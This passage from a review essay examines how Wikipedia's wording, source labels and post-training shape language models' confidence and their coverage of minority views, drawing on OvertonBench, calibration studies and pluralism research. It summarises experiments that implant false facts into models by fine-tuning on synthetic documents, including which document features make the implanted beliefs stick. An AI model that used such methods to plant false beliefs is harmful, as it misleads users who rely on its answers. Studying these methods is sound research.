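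One of the 24 false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking the model about baking temperatures, the researchers gave it tasks where the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models trained on the documents usually acted on the false facts in them. Telling a model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should rely on common sense, reduced this only slightly. Models also stuck to most of the false facts through a four-turn argument with another model. The exceptions were mainly facts that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

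This took far more text than 118 edits. The false facts typically began to appear in the models' answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or between one and five million tokens. Fine-tuning also comes after pretraining and concentrates on a single subject, so the same documents might have had less effect if they were scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

To find out which features of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues started with vague, inconsistent and obviously artificial ones and had a language model revise them in different ways. Training implanted the false facts much more effectively when the revisions made the documents support them more directly or more consistently. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

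The result on directness is a reason to expect firm wording to have some effect. But the experiment compared vague support with direct support, in documents that all treated the false fact as true, and vagueness is different from hedging. "Bakers use very hot ovens" is vague because it hardly mentions the claim about cakes, while "Some bakers think cakes need 450°F" is hedged because it states the claim clearly but adds doubt.

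### Political associations in Wikipedia and OpenAI's models

Another way to look for Wikipedia's influence is to check whether a finished model has the same slant. Rozado (2024) used GPT-3.5 to label the sentiment of Wikipedia passages that mention any of 1,628 politically charged terms, mostly the names of politicians, journalists and institutions. He wrote the report, *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Names on the political right tended to appear in somewhat more negative passages than names on the left, but there was no such pattern for American think tanks or British members of parliament.

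Rozado then compared Wikipedia with OpenAI's models using *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. He trained one set of embeddings on Wikipedia alone and obtained another from OpenAI. In each set, he measured how close the political terms were to positive words and to negative ones. He took the positive and negative words from an existing list, so this step didn't depend on GPT-3.5's labels.

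Rozado describes the correlation between the two sets of associations as mild to moderate. If that means a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5, as it often does, one set would account for between 9% and 25% of the variation in the other.

Rozado thinks Wikipedia's influence on the models is the most likely explanation. He can reasonably rule out the reverse, because most of Wikipedia's text is older than ChatGPT. But he accepts that something else could have influenced both. News coverage is an obvious candidate, because newspapers write about politicians, Wikipedia's editors cite the newspapers, and OpenAI trains its models on web pages that include plenty of news. Suppose the associations in the press have a correlation of 0.7 with those in Wikipedia and 0.7 with those in OpenAI's embeddings. If nothing else connects Wikipedia and the embeddings, their associations will have a correlation of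 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, even if OpenAI never used Wikipedia.

It would help to look at politicians whom Wikipedia and the press treat differently. If OpenAI's embeddings followed Wikipedia rather than the press on those names, a common source would be a much less convincing explanation. Sentiment is also only loosely related to certainty. An article could describe a senator's scandal in very negative terms while attributing every accusation, or it could praise the senator in Wikipedia's own voice.

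### Does text that looks reliable count for more?

The simple frequency calculation gives a passage from an encyclopedia the same weight as one from a forum. If models learn to give some sources more weight than others, Wikipedia could have more influence than its small share of the training text suggests.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed that this kind of trust is possible in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text defined these aliases and marked each definition with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the "reliable" tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the "unreliable" tag never did.

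The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which definitions were right. When the model later answered questions about these aliases, it still relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. Ordinary training had changed how much it learned from each kind of text. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models.

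When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen, even better than on those with the reliable tag. This result is hard to explain. The paper uses Wikipedia and the forum 4chan to illustrate the idea, but the experiment included neither.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, used recognisable styles of writing instead of tags. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in the newspaper-style biographies and in Paris in 1803 in the novel-style ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on five biographies of each kind per person, then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability.

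The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version for 63.9% of the facts, and over the social media version for 60.7%. It had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It favoured a correctly spelled biography over one full of spelling mistakes 59.5% of the time. Dates of birth account for a good part of the preference for newspapers over novels, and without them the figure falls from 63.9% to about 60%. The preference was equally strong when the researchers wrote the test in the style of a novel, so the test sentences' resemblance to newspaper prose doesn't fully explain it.

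Li and colleagues think models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of their training data. To test this, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspaper version or the novel version. When the added biographies supported both versions equally, the model no longer favoured newspapers. When nine in ten supported the novel version, the model favoured novels, even for people who appeared in none of the added biographies. How much a model relies on encyclopedic prose could therefore depend on how often other sources agree with it, and for Wikipedia that agreement would come largely from undisputed matters, such as the populations of towns.

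Slocum and colleagues looked for the same effect and didn't find it. The false facts took hold just as firmly whether the revised documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the facts' hold a little on some tests.

The two findings may be compatible. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the training text contradicted itself, so the model could use style to choose between two versions. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same false fact, so the model never had to choose between conflicting sources, such as a famous professor and an anonymous blogger. Text about disputed claims on the real web is more like the training text in Li and colleagues' experiment.

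Style and source also matter when a model is given new information while answering, as when a chatbot searches the web. In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023), researchers presented false information as Twitter posts, blogs, news reports or research papers. The more credible the format, the more often the models answered wrongly. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models passages that contradicted each other. The models favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Models might also favor a claim that a dozen websites have copied from each other over a conflicting claim in an encyclopedia.

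### Training with source addresses

Developers can make a source stand out in training data by labelling it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with seven times as much junk text. When each fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Adding a special marker to the start of each useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two, even though the model wasn't told what the marker meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. The marker is less useful for facts that appear more often, because with 1,000 appearances of each fact, junk cut storage by only a factor of 1.3 even without a marker.

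Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their method, MeCo, puts the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page for the first 90% of training, then leaves it out for the last 10% so that the model also learns to work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

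The model benefited from knowing which pages came from the same site, rather than from learning which websites to trust. When the researchers replaced each address with a meaningless string of characters, the average score was exactly the same.

The addresses also let users steer the finished model. When a prompt began with en.wikipedia.org, the model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than an ordinary model given no address. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with a trivia site's address, 53.6% with 4chan's, and 54.7% with no address. An invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved its score on another test. Nobody measured whether Wikipedia's address made the answers sound more certain.

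There is a reason to think it might. A model that has learned to associate claims with sources can be thought of as guessing where a text comes from and averaging over the possibilities:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, source)

In an earlier example, a model gave a claim a probability of 0.90 after encyclopedic text and 0.69 after other text. If a prompt has a 5% chance of coming from an encyclopedia, the claim gets a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.69, or about 0.70. If the prompt begins with Wikipedia's address, the chance that it comes from an encyclopedia rises to nearly 100%, and the claim gets about 0.90. The probability would rise this much even though the address adds no information about the claim itself.

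Labels can also make models perform worse. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols produced by artificial grammars, some with labels identifying the grammar behind each string. They then had the models complete new, unlabeled strings. Given only the first five symbols, a model trained without labels produced a grammatical string 81% of the time, while one trained with the most detailed labels never did. Given 25 symbols, the model trained with the most detailed labels got 83% right, about the same as the model trained without labels, and models trained with less detailed labels did slightly better. Higuchi and colleagues explain that seeing labels on about half of their training strings left the models worse at working out the grammar from only a few symbols.

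Their appendix includes one of the few direct measurements of calibration in this area. They compared each model's confidence in the next symbol with how often it was right, and found no significant difference between models trained with and without labels. This suggests that labelling the sources doesn't by itself make a model overconfident, but they made the comparison on strings without labels, and the symbols don't assert anything that could be disputed.

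### The same articles in three wordings

None of these experiments varies how firmly the training text states a claim while keeping the claim and topic the same. Researchers could do this by taking 600 disputed claims from Wikipedia and writing three versions of each article. One would state the claim as fact, another would attribute it to a named scholar, and the third would describe an open dispute. The versions would otherwise have to match as closely as possible, including in length and other facts. For example, if the attributed version of an article on the *Iliad* credits the claim to Martin West, the version that states it as fact should mention West elsewhere, so that both name the same people.

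Some claims are easier to believe than others, so it would be a mistake to use one wording for one set of claims and another wording for a different set. Training three models and rotating the wordings avoids this problem:

| | Claims 1–200 | Claims 201–400 | Claims 401–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Firm | Attributed | Open dispute |
| Model B | Attributed | Open dispute | Firm |
| Model C | Open dispute | Firm | Attributed |

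Each claim appears once in every wording, so researchers can compare a model's confidence in the same claim under all three wordings. A fourth model, trained without the articles, would provide a baseline. This experiment tests whether the wording of a claim changes a model's confidence in that claim, whereas the earlier experiment on encyclopedic prose tests whether a style spreads to claims the model has never seen in that style.

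For each claim, the researchers would record how often the model chose it when forced to pick a side, the model's stated confidence, and whether its answer mentioned the other view. If firmly worded articles raised every measure of confidence, Wikipedia's wording would be affecting what models treat as true, whereas a change only in the tone of the answers would mean the models had just picked up a way of phrasing things.

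The attributed version might produce the most useful result. Slocum and colleagues found that changing which people or institutions their documents credited, or crediting none, made no difference. A model might likewise learn "a single poet composed the *Iliad*" from a sentence that gives it only as West's opinion. If so, Wikipedia's attribution rules would protect the article's readers but not people who ask a chatbot, and only an explicit description of the dispute would make the model more cautious.

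The researchers would also need to vary the amount of text. A single article would probably have no measurable effect on what a model says about a well-known claim, so they could train on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 paraphrases of each article. With 600 claims, they could detect quite small effects. If the difference between two wordings varies across claims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. With only 36 claims, the number of pairs in the animal welfare study, the standard error would be 3.3 points. Each model would also need several training runs, since Brazilek and colleagues found that the order of the passages affected which ones ranked highest.

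Much of the material for this experiment already exists. Li and colleagues' biographies come close to what is needed, but all their styles state the facts flatly. Researchers could write new templates stating that Olivia Hamilton was born in Paris, that she was born in Paris according to one biographer, or that biographers disagree about whether she was born in Paris or Tokyo. Because she is invented, the model would have no earlier information about her. For real claims, Wikipedia's edit histories contain many sentences from before and after an editor made them more neutral, including those that Ashkinaze and colleagues used to test GPT-4. Those edits change other things besides firmness, so researchers would have to select pairs in which the editor only added or removed a hedge or an attribution.

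## Which minority views do models leave out?

An article stating that a single poet composed the *Iliad* leaves out other views of its authorship, and a model trained on the article might leave them out too. Whether that is a fault depends on who holds those views, because a view can be rare among experts but common among the public, or the reverse.

Suppose 45% of adults in a country believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but only 2% of the doctors who treat arthritis agree. Under Wikipedia's rule of due weight, the article on arthritis might give the belief one sentence, calling it a common mistake. That is the right treatment, even though the belief is popular. A chatbot asked whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis should also answer "no" without presenting the believers as one side of a debate.

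Suppose 30% of classicists think that several poets composed the *Iliad*, but only 1% of the public has heard the idea. Wikipedia's due weight policy would give this view plenty of space, even though a public opinion survey would barely detect it.

Neither example shows how models should handle disagreements about values. If 30% of people want the Parthenon sculptures to stay in London, an answer that omits their view ignores a large part of the public on a question where experts have no special authority. Wikipedia's due weight policy doesn't fully protect their view, because it relies on sources by curators, lawyers and newspaper columnists, who are a small part of the public.

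### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper about building AI systems for people with different values, defines three ways in which a model can be *pluralistic*. An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A *steerable* model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective when asked. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

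The table applies these to an invented survey in which 60% of people want the sculptures returned to Greece, 30% want them to stay in London and 10% want the two countries to share them.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | How it differs from due weight |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Describes all three views in one answer | Includes every reasonable view, however few people hold it |
| Steerable | Argues for London when a user asks it to | Takes a side on request, which a Wikipedia article should never do |
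| Distributional | Favours Greece in about 60 of 100 answers, London in 30 and sharing in 10 | Counts people instead of sources, and each answer can be one-sided |

Sanger's 2002 rule, to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute", was close to the first kind. The modern rule also requires proportion, which makes it look more like the third kind, but the proportions have to fit into one text that every reader sees.

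Proportion and coverage conflict mainly when space is short. A view with a 10% share gets 100 words in a 1,000-word article, which is enough to explain it, but only ten words in a 100-word chatbot answer, where its supporters may not recognise it. Due weight is also hardest to apply to the disputes where coverage matters most. Johnson and colleagues note that editors struggle with ongoing controversies, because not enough time has passed for anyone to organise the sources and their positions.

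Overton pluralism is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The belief about knuckles might qualify by the second test. They intend Overton pluralism for questions without an established correct answer. But their test for a correct answer is conclusive proof or the agreement of an overwhelming majority, and a well-supported medical finding that 45% of people reject may have neither. They acknowledge the danger of false balance and suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A model could then mention the belief about knuckles while making clear that almost no specialist shares it.

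### How OvertonBench counts views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured the first kind of pluralism by asking people whether models' answers represented them. Their test, OvertonBench, has 15 questions about American political topics such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" and "Should family always stick together?"

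The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 respondents. Participants first wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they read at least ten statements by other participants and voted on whether they agreed with each one.

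A program adapted from the online discussion tool Polis grouped people whose votes were similar and chose the number of groups that separated them most clearly. Each group counts as one view. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

A model's answer *covers* a view if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". If a group's three members rate an answer 5, 4 and 3, the average is 4 and the answer covers their view. With ratings of 5, 3 and 3, it doesn't. The score for one question is:

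coverage = (number of views the answer covers) / (number of views found)

A model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions. A weighted version counts the people in the covered groups instead of the groups.

On a poster about the study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues use the example of whether the government should strictly regulate carbon emissions. One group of 49 people wanted strict rules, a group of three wanted to balance rules against economic growth, and a group of eight opposed regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini gave an answer favoring strict rules, which covered only the largest group. It scored 0.33 for covering one of the three groups, and its weighted score was 0.82 because that group had 49 of the 60 people. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave an answer favoring a balanced approach, which covered only the group of three. It also scored 0.33, but its weighted score was 0.05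 because that group had 3 of the 60 people.

The paper's detailed results list a fourth group for this question, and the figures imply that it had one member. Counting that person as a group lowers o4-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.25. On another question, about gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 views among 61 people, and the published scores imply that at least 11 of those views belonged to one person each. A low unweighted score can therefore mean that a model missed many individuals' particular combinations of opinions, which is less worrying than missing a view shared by a tenth of the country.

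### What the scores show

The table gives the scores after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
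| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.35 to 0.41. The models are hard to tell apart, and only Gemma 3 differed significantly from the average in the first column. Their ranking also depends on the subject. DeepSeek V3 did worst on the political questions and best on the others, while o4-mini did best on the political questions and second worst on the others.

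Together, the eight models' answers cover 69% of the views, so the models don't all leave out the same ones. None of the answers included the other 31%.

Judging by the weighted scores, models don't simply include the majority's view and drop the rest. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. On gun control, about 61% of participants wanted stricter laws. The answer from o4-mini covered that view and one of the five others, while the other seven models covered none of the six. Larger groups tended to feel better represented, but the correlation between a group's size and its average rating was only 0.25.

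Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it, which makes it hard for a large group to reach an average of 4. Some participants may also have given a fair summary of both sides a 3 because it didn't endorse their own side. If so, the test penalises the kind of answer that Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires.

All eight models are now well behind the best ones. To test newer models cheaply, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how participants would rate the models' answers to the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all. These predictions deserve little trust, because ranking the original eight models by predicted scores alone gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Gemini's predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first,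 while people had put it seventh. The paper reports an average rank correlation of 0.88, but it replaced the ratings of only one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven.

### Why a neutral answer can cover few views

The researchers compared their results with those of Model Slant, an earlier study in which people judged whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Seven models and 15 questions appeared in both studies. All seven models had slant scores below zero, meaning that people thought they favoured Democrats, and a score closer to zero meant a more neutral model. The correlation between coverage and slant was −0.41, so the more neutral models tended to cover fewer views.

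With only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. One model, o4-mini, may account for much of the result, because it had the highest coverage on these questions and one of the strongest slants. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, treat the correlation as proof that covering many views is different from giving safe, centrist answers. That distinction is sound with or without the correlation.

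In its answer about carbon emissions, Llama 4 Maverick favored a balanced approach. That was one of the views in dispute, although it sounds neutral, and only three people held it. An equally neutral answer could cover all three views by reporting that some people want strict rules, others oppose regulation, and others want a compromise. Wikipedia's policy calls for this kind of answer, so a model that had learned the policy well should score higher than these models did.

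### Coverage and validity

A model could raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research up to October 2026, therefore pair coverage with *validity*:

validity = (views both in the answer and held by people) / (views in the answer)

Suppose people hold five views about the Parthenon sculptures and a model's answer lists four views, three of which match theirs. Its coverage is 60% and its validity 75%. If the answer lists ten views and four match, coverage rises to 80% but validity falls to 40%. OvertonBench measures only coverage, so adding views that nobody holds doesn't lower a model's score.

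*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 human-written essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays by five models on the same questions. When given only the question, models from different companies repeatedly made the same argument. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five argued for keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about cultural differences in hygiene, religious purification and accepting life's messiness, none of which appeared in the models' main arguments.

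The researchers then asked each model for a set of essays that differed as much as possible. A typical model made about half of the human writers' distinct main arguments, and between 48% and 60% of its arguments matched one of theirs. Together, the five models produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made but only 68% of those made by one person. This gap is better evidence than OvertonBench's scores that models tend to leave out rare views in particular.

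The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each debate had about five human essays on average, so an argument that matches none of them may have plenty of supporters elsewhere, and the true validity is probably higher. The newspaper also invited its writers, and an editor has good reason to choose people who will say different things.

The models' essays were less varied than the human essays and also less forceful. In debates with two clear sides, 76% of the human essays took a strong position, compared with 63% of the models' essays when the models received only the question. A model can therefore leave out views without sounding too sure.

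Any measure of coverage or validity also depends on whose views set the standard. Greeks and Britons might produce different lists of reasonable positions on the Parthenon sculptures. Wu and Bodhwani found only four papers on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, and all four used a whole population as the standard. None compared countries or groups within a country.

### Which positions will a model argue for?

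Some views missing from a model's usual answer appear when a user asks for them. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) tested the extent of this in 27 models using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from socially authoritarian to libertarian. The researchers told each model to adopt one of eight extreme positions, such as "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian", and write a short essay on each statement. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. The plotted results showed the range of positions each model would argue for, which the paper calls the model's political Overton window.

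The models' windows, meaning the range of positions they would argue for, covered from 0.3% of the possible area for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most models would argue for strongly left-wing, socially liberal positions, but not for most authoritarian positions, nor for those that combined right-wing economics with social liberalism. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini leaned strongly left and liberal when given no role, yet its window covered 62.5% of the area.

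Despite its name, this test is closer to a measure of steerability than of Overton pluralism. A wide window means that a user who already knows about a view can get the model to defend it. Someone who has never heard of the view won't know to ask, so it matters more to them whether the model's ordinary answer mentions it. A narrow window is ambiguous, because the model may have refused the role or played it badly. The researchers took only one sample per prompt for almost every model, and readers can't tell from the size of a window which of the 62 statements a model wouldn't argue for.

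### Is Wikipedia responsible for the gaps?

Nobody appears to have compared the views in models' answers with those in the matching Wikipedia articles. In the closest study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues compared individual claims. They had 27 models write about 155 topics using 200 English prompts, split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning. They measured the variety of claims with the exponential of the entropy, which gives an effective number of claims. Four equally common claims give 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

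Every model's claims were less varied than those on the web pages Google returned for the same topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective 2,621 claims per topic compared with 3,110 for the web pages. Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, and small models more varied claims than large ones.

For topics tied to eight countries, Wright and colleagues also checked which claims matched Wikipedia's article in English and which matched the one in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims that matched the English article were significantly more varied, and for none were the claims that matched the local article significantly more varied. English Wikipedia may have shaped the models' knowledge, but English newspapers and books could have produced the same result, and the English prompts would favour English sources in any case. The study also counts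 undisputed facts, such as "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", so it doesn't measure the variety of viewpoints alone.

Another indirect comparison comes from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its language model, Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that its articles differed most from Wikipedia's on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, where the average similarity was 0.73, compared with 0.82 on other subjects. So a model can write an encyclopedia without copying Wikipedia's treatment of disputes. But this is weak evidence of what models do by default, since xAI may have told Grok to follow Wikipedia less closely on those subjects. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several language models judge 1,394 pairs of articles and found that neither encyclopedia was consistently neutral, but it didn't count the views in each.

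Something other than encyclopedia framing must explain much of what models leave out on questions about values and everyday life. On OvertonBench's 45 questions of this kind, the best model covered only 49% of the views. Encyclopedias don't try to answer such questions. Wikipedia has no settled text, for example, on whether to leave a job with a poor work–life balance or how to ask a friend to repay a loan. If encyclopedia text caused most of the gaps, models should do well on these questions.

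Coverage was even lower on the political questions, which Wikipedia discusses at length. That fits the suspicion about Wikipedia, but the political questions also had more views to cover, an average of 9.6 against 7.1, although the number of views correlated only weakly with coverage (−0.17). Developers may also have trained their models to be careful about politics. That training could itself reflect Wikipedia's influence, since *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) describes training models to answer in a style related to Wikipedia's neutrality policy. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that other training can raise coverage, so at least some omissions come from how a model answers and not from what it has read.

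Two simpler explanations apply to every subject. Rare views seldom appear in newspapers, books, forums or Wikipedia, so a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would seldom mention them. A short answer also has no room for many views, such as the 19 positions OvertonBench found on whether to fire government workers.

A direct comparison would have to account for how popular each view is. Suppose a survey finds ten views about the Parthenon sculptures, and Wikipedia's article includes six. A model mentions five of those six but only one of the other four. The article may have influenced the model, or editors may have included the six best-known views, which the model could have learned from other sources. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare views that have similar public support and press coverage, some included in the article and some omitted.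 OvertonBench's published data would be a good place to start, because it already identifies the views on 15 political questions and records which models covered them.

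## How much comes from post-training, and can it be corrected?

A chatbot that treats the authorship of the *Iliad* as settled may have learned to do so from an encyclopedia or from post-training, in which people rated its answers. If the raters liked firm answers in an even tone, the chatbot would sound like an encyclopedia whatever Wikipedia's editors had written. Post-training is the main alternative to Wikipedia as an explanation, and its advantage is that it affects answers on every subject. It could therefore also explain why models sound too sure about trivia and why they leave out views on everyday questions that no encyclopedia tries to answer.

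### How rewards change a model's probabilities

In pretraining, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its text. Rewards work differently. Suppose a base model answers "one poet" 70% of the time and "several poets" 30% of the time, and raters give the first answer an average of 0.7 points and the second 0.3. If the model gives the first answer with probability x, its expected reward is:

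0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

This is highest when x is 1, so the model does best by never mentioning several poets.

Developers usually restrain this tendency with a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. In the standard form, which *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* sets out, training maximises the average reward minus τ times the drift. The best compromise is then:

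new odds = old odds × exp(Δr / τ)

Δr is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The old odds on "one poet" are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. With no new evidence about Homer, that probability rises to 86% if τ is 0.4 and to 99% if τ is 0.1.

On disputed claims, the formula pushes the model towards whichever answer raters score highest, whether or not that answer is firm. If raters give the most points to an answer that describes both positions, the model will give that answer nearly every time.

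There is some evidence that human raters dislike expressions of uncertainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against them in human ratings used in post-training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models, the programs that learn to predict such ratings, tended to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Training on these ratings penalises a model for hedging even when the hedge is accurate.

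However, people who compared GPT-4's rewrites of Wikipedia sentences with those by Wikipedia editors usually judged GPT-4's more neutral, and GPT-4's often contained extra hedges. They were judging neutrality rather than helpfulness, so developers' instructions to raters may matter as much as the raters' own tastes.

### Calibration before and after

The best-known comparison of one model before and after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gave GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The error was 0.007 for the base model, which is close to perfect, and 0.074 for the post-trained model. Post-training thus opened a gap of about seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The comparison covers only one model and measures its internal confidence, taken from the probabilities it gave to the answer options.

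Later measurements are less clear-cut. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models to answer three sets of factual questions and state their confidence in each answer. The table gives the results for four of the models on a hard set, SimpleQA, and an easy one, TriviaQA.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: calibration error |
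|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 35% | 0.450 | 90% | 0.071 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | Yes | 13% | 0.760 | 83% | 0.070 |
| Qwen QwQ (32 billion) | No | 8% | 0.680 | 75% | 0.158 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Yes | 5% | 0.810 | 67% | 0.221 |

The Qwen model, which Chhikara describes as tuned on examples alone, was better calibrated than the larger Llama on the hard questions and worse on the easy ones. Chhikara concludes that training on human feedback doesn't guarantee good calibration. But the models differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of feedback on any of them. Chhikara also cites earlier research in which post-training preserved or improved calibration. In tests with TracVC, the attribution method, stages of post-training moved the method's ratio in different directions in different models.

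Calibration also depended heavily on the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4o's calibration error was more than six times as large on SimpleQA as on TriviaQA. If a model finds a scholarly dispute as hard as the SimpleQA questions, it could be badly overconfident for reasons that have little to do with raters or encyclopedias. None of these measurements used contested claims, so there are no figures for calibration on such claims before and after post-training.

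### From one side to both

In one before-and-after comparison, post-training made a model's answers less one-sided. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with the chatbot that Meta made from it. They sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chatbot's answers shifted strongly towards "both".

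| | Average length in words | Similarity between answers | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Base model shown worked examples | 203 | 0.23 | 4.00 |
| Chatbot | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 |

Similarity here is the share of distinct word stems that two answers to the same question have in common. GPT-4 rated helpfulness. The chatbot's answers to the same question became more alike, but each answer contained more. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chatbot had moved from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism.

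Suppose the base model says "one poet" in seven answers out of ten and "several poets" in three, while the chatbot describes both positions every time. Someone who asks the chatbot once learns about both, which is an improvement. But the 7-to-3 split is lost unless the chatbot also reports how scholars divide. The change would also make some measures of confidence misleading. Semantic entropy would fall from 0.61 to 0 because all ten answers now mean the same thing, so the chatbot would look more certain than the base model even though it describes both positions.

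Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had lost anything useful. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, material that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to come from answers that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4 had itself been through post-training and may have marked down a rare view that the base model expressed clumsily. An answer that gives "both" sides also covers only two views, while OvertonBench found seven or more on a typical question.

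The base model could do much of this without further training. Three worked examples in the prompt made its answers longer and more helpful. With better-chosen examples and hints about vocabulary, its answers resembled those of post-trained models about as closely as those models' answers resembled each other. Post-training seems to have selected a style that the base model had already learned. If so, the two explanations overlap, because models may learn partly from Wikipedia to set out both sides in an even tone, and raters may then make that tone the default.

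Giving both sides isn't always an improvement. One of the controversial questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Lake and colleagues reported the shift towards "both" for all the questions together, so their result mixes better answers to open questions with possible false balance on settled ones.

### What developers ask for

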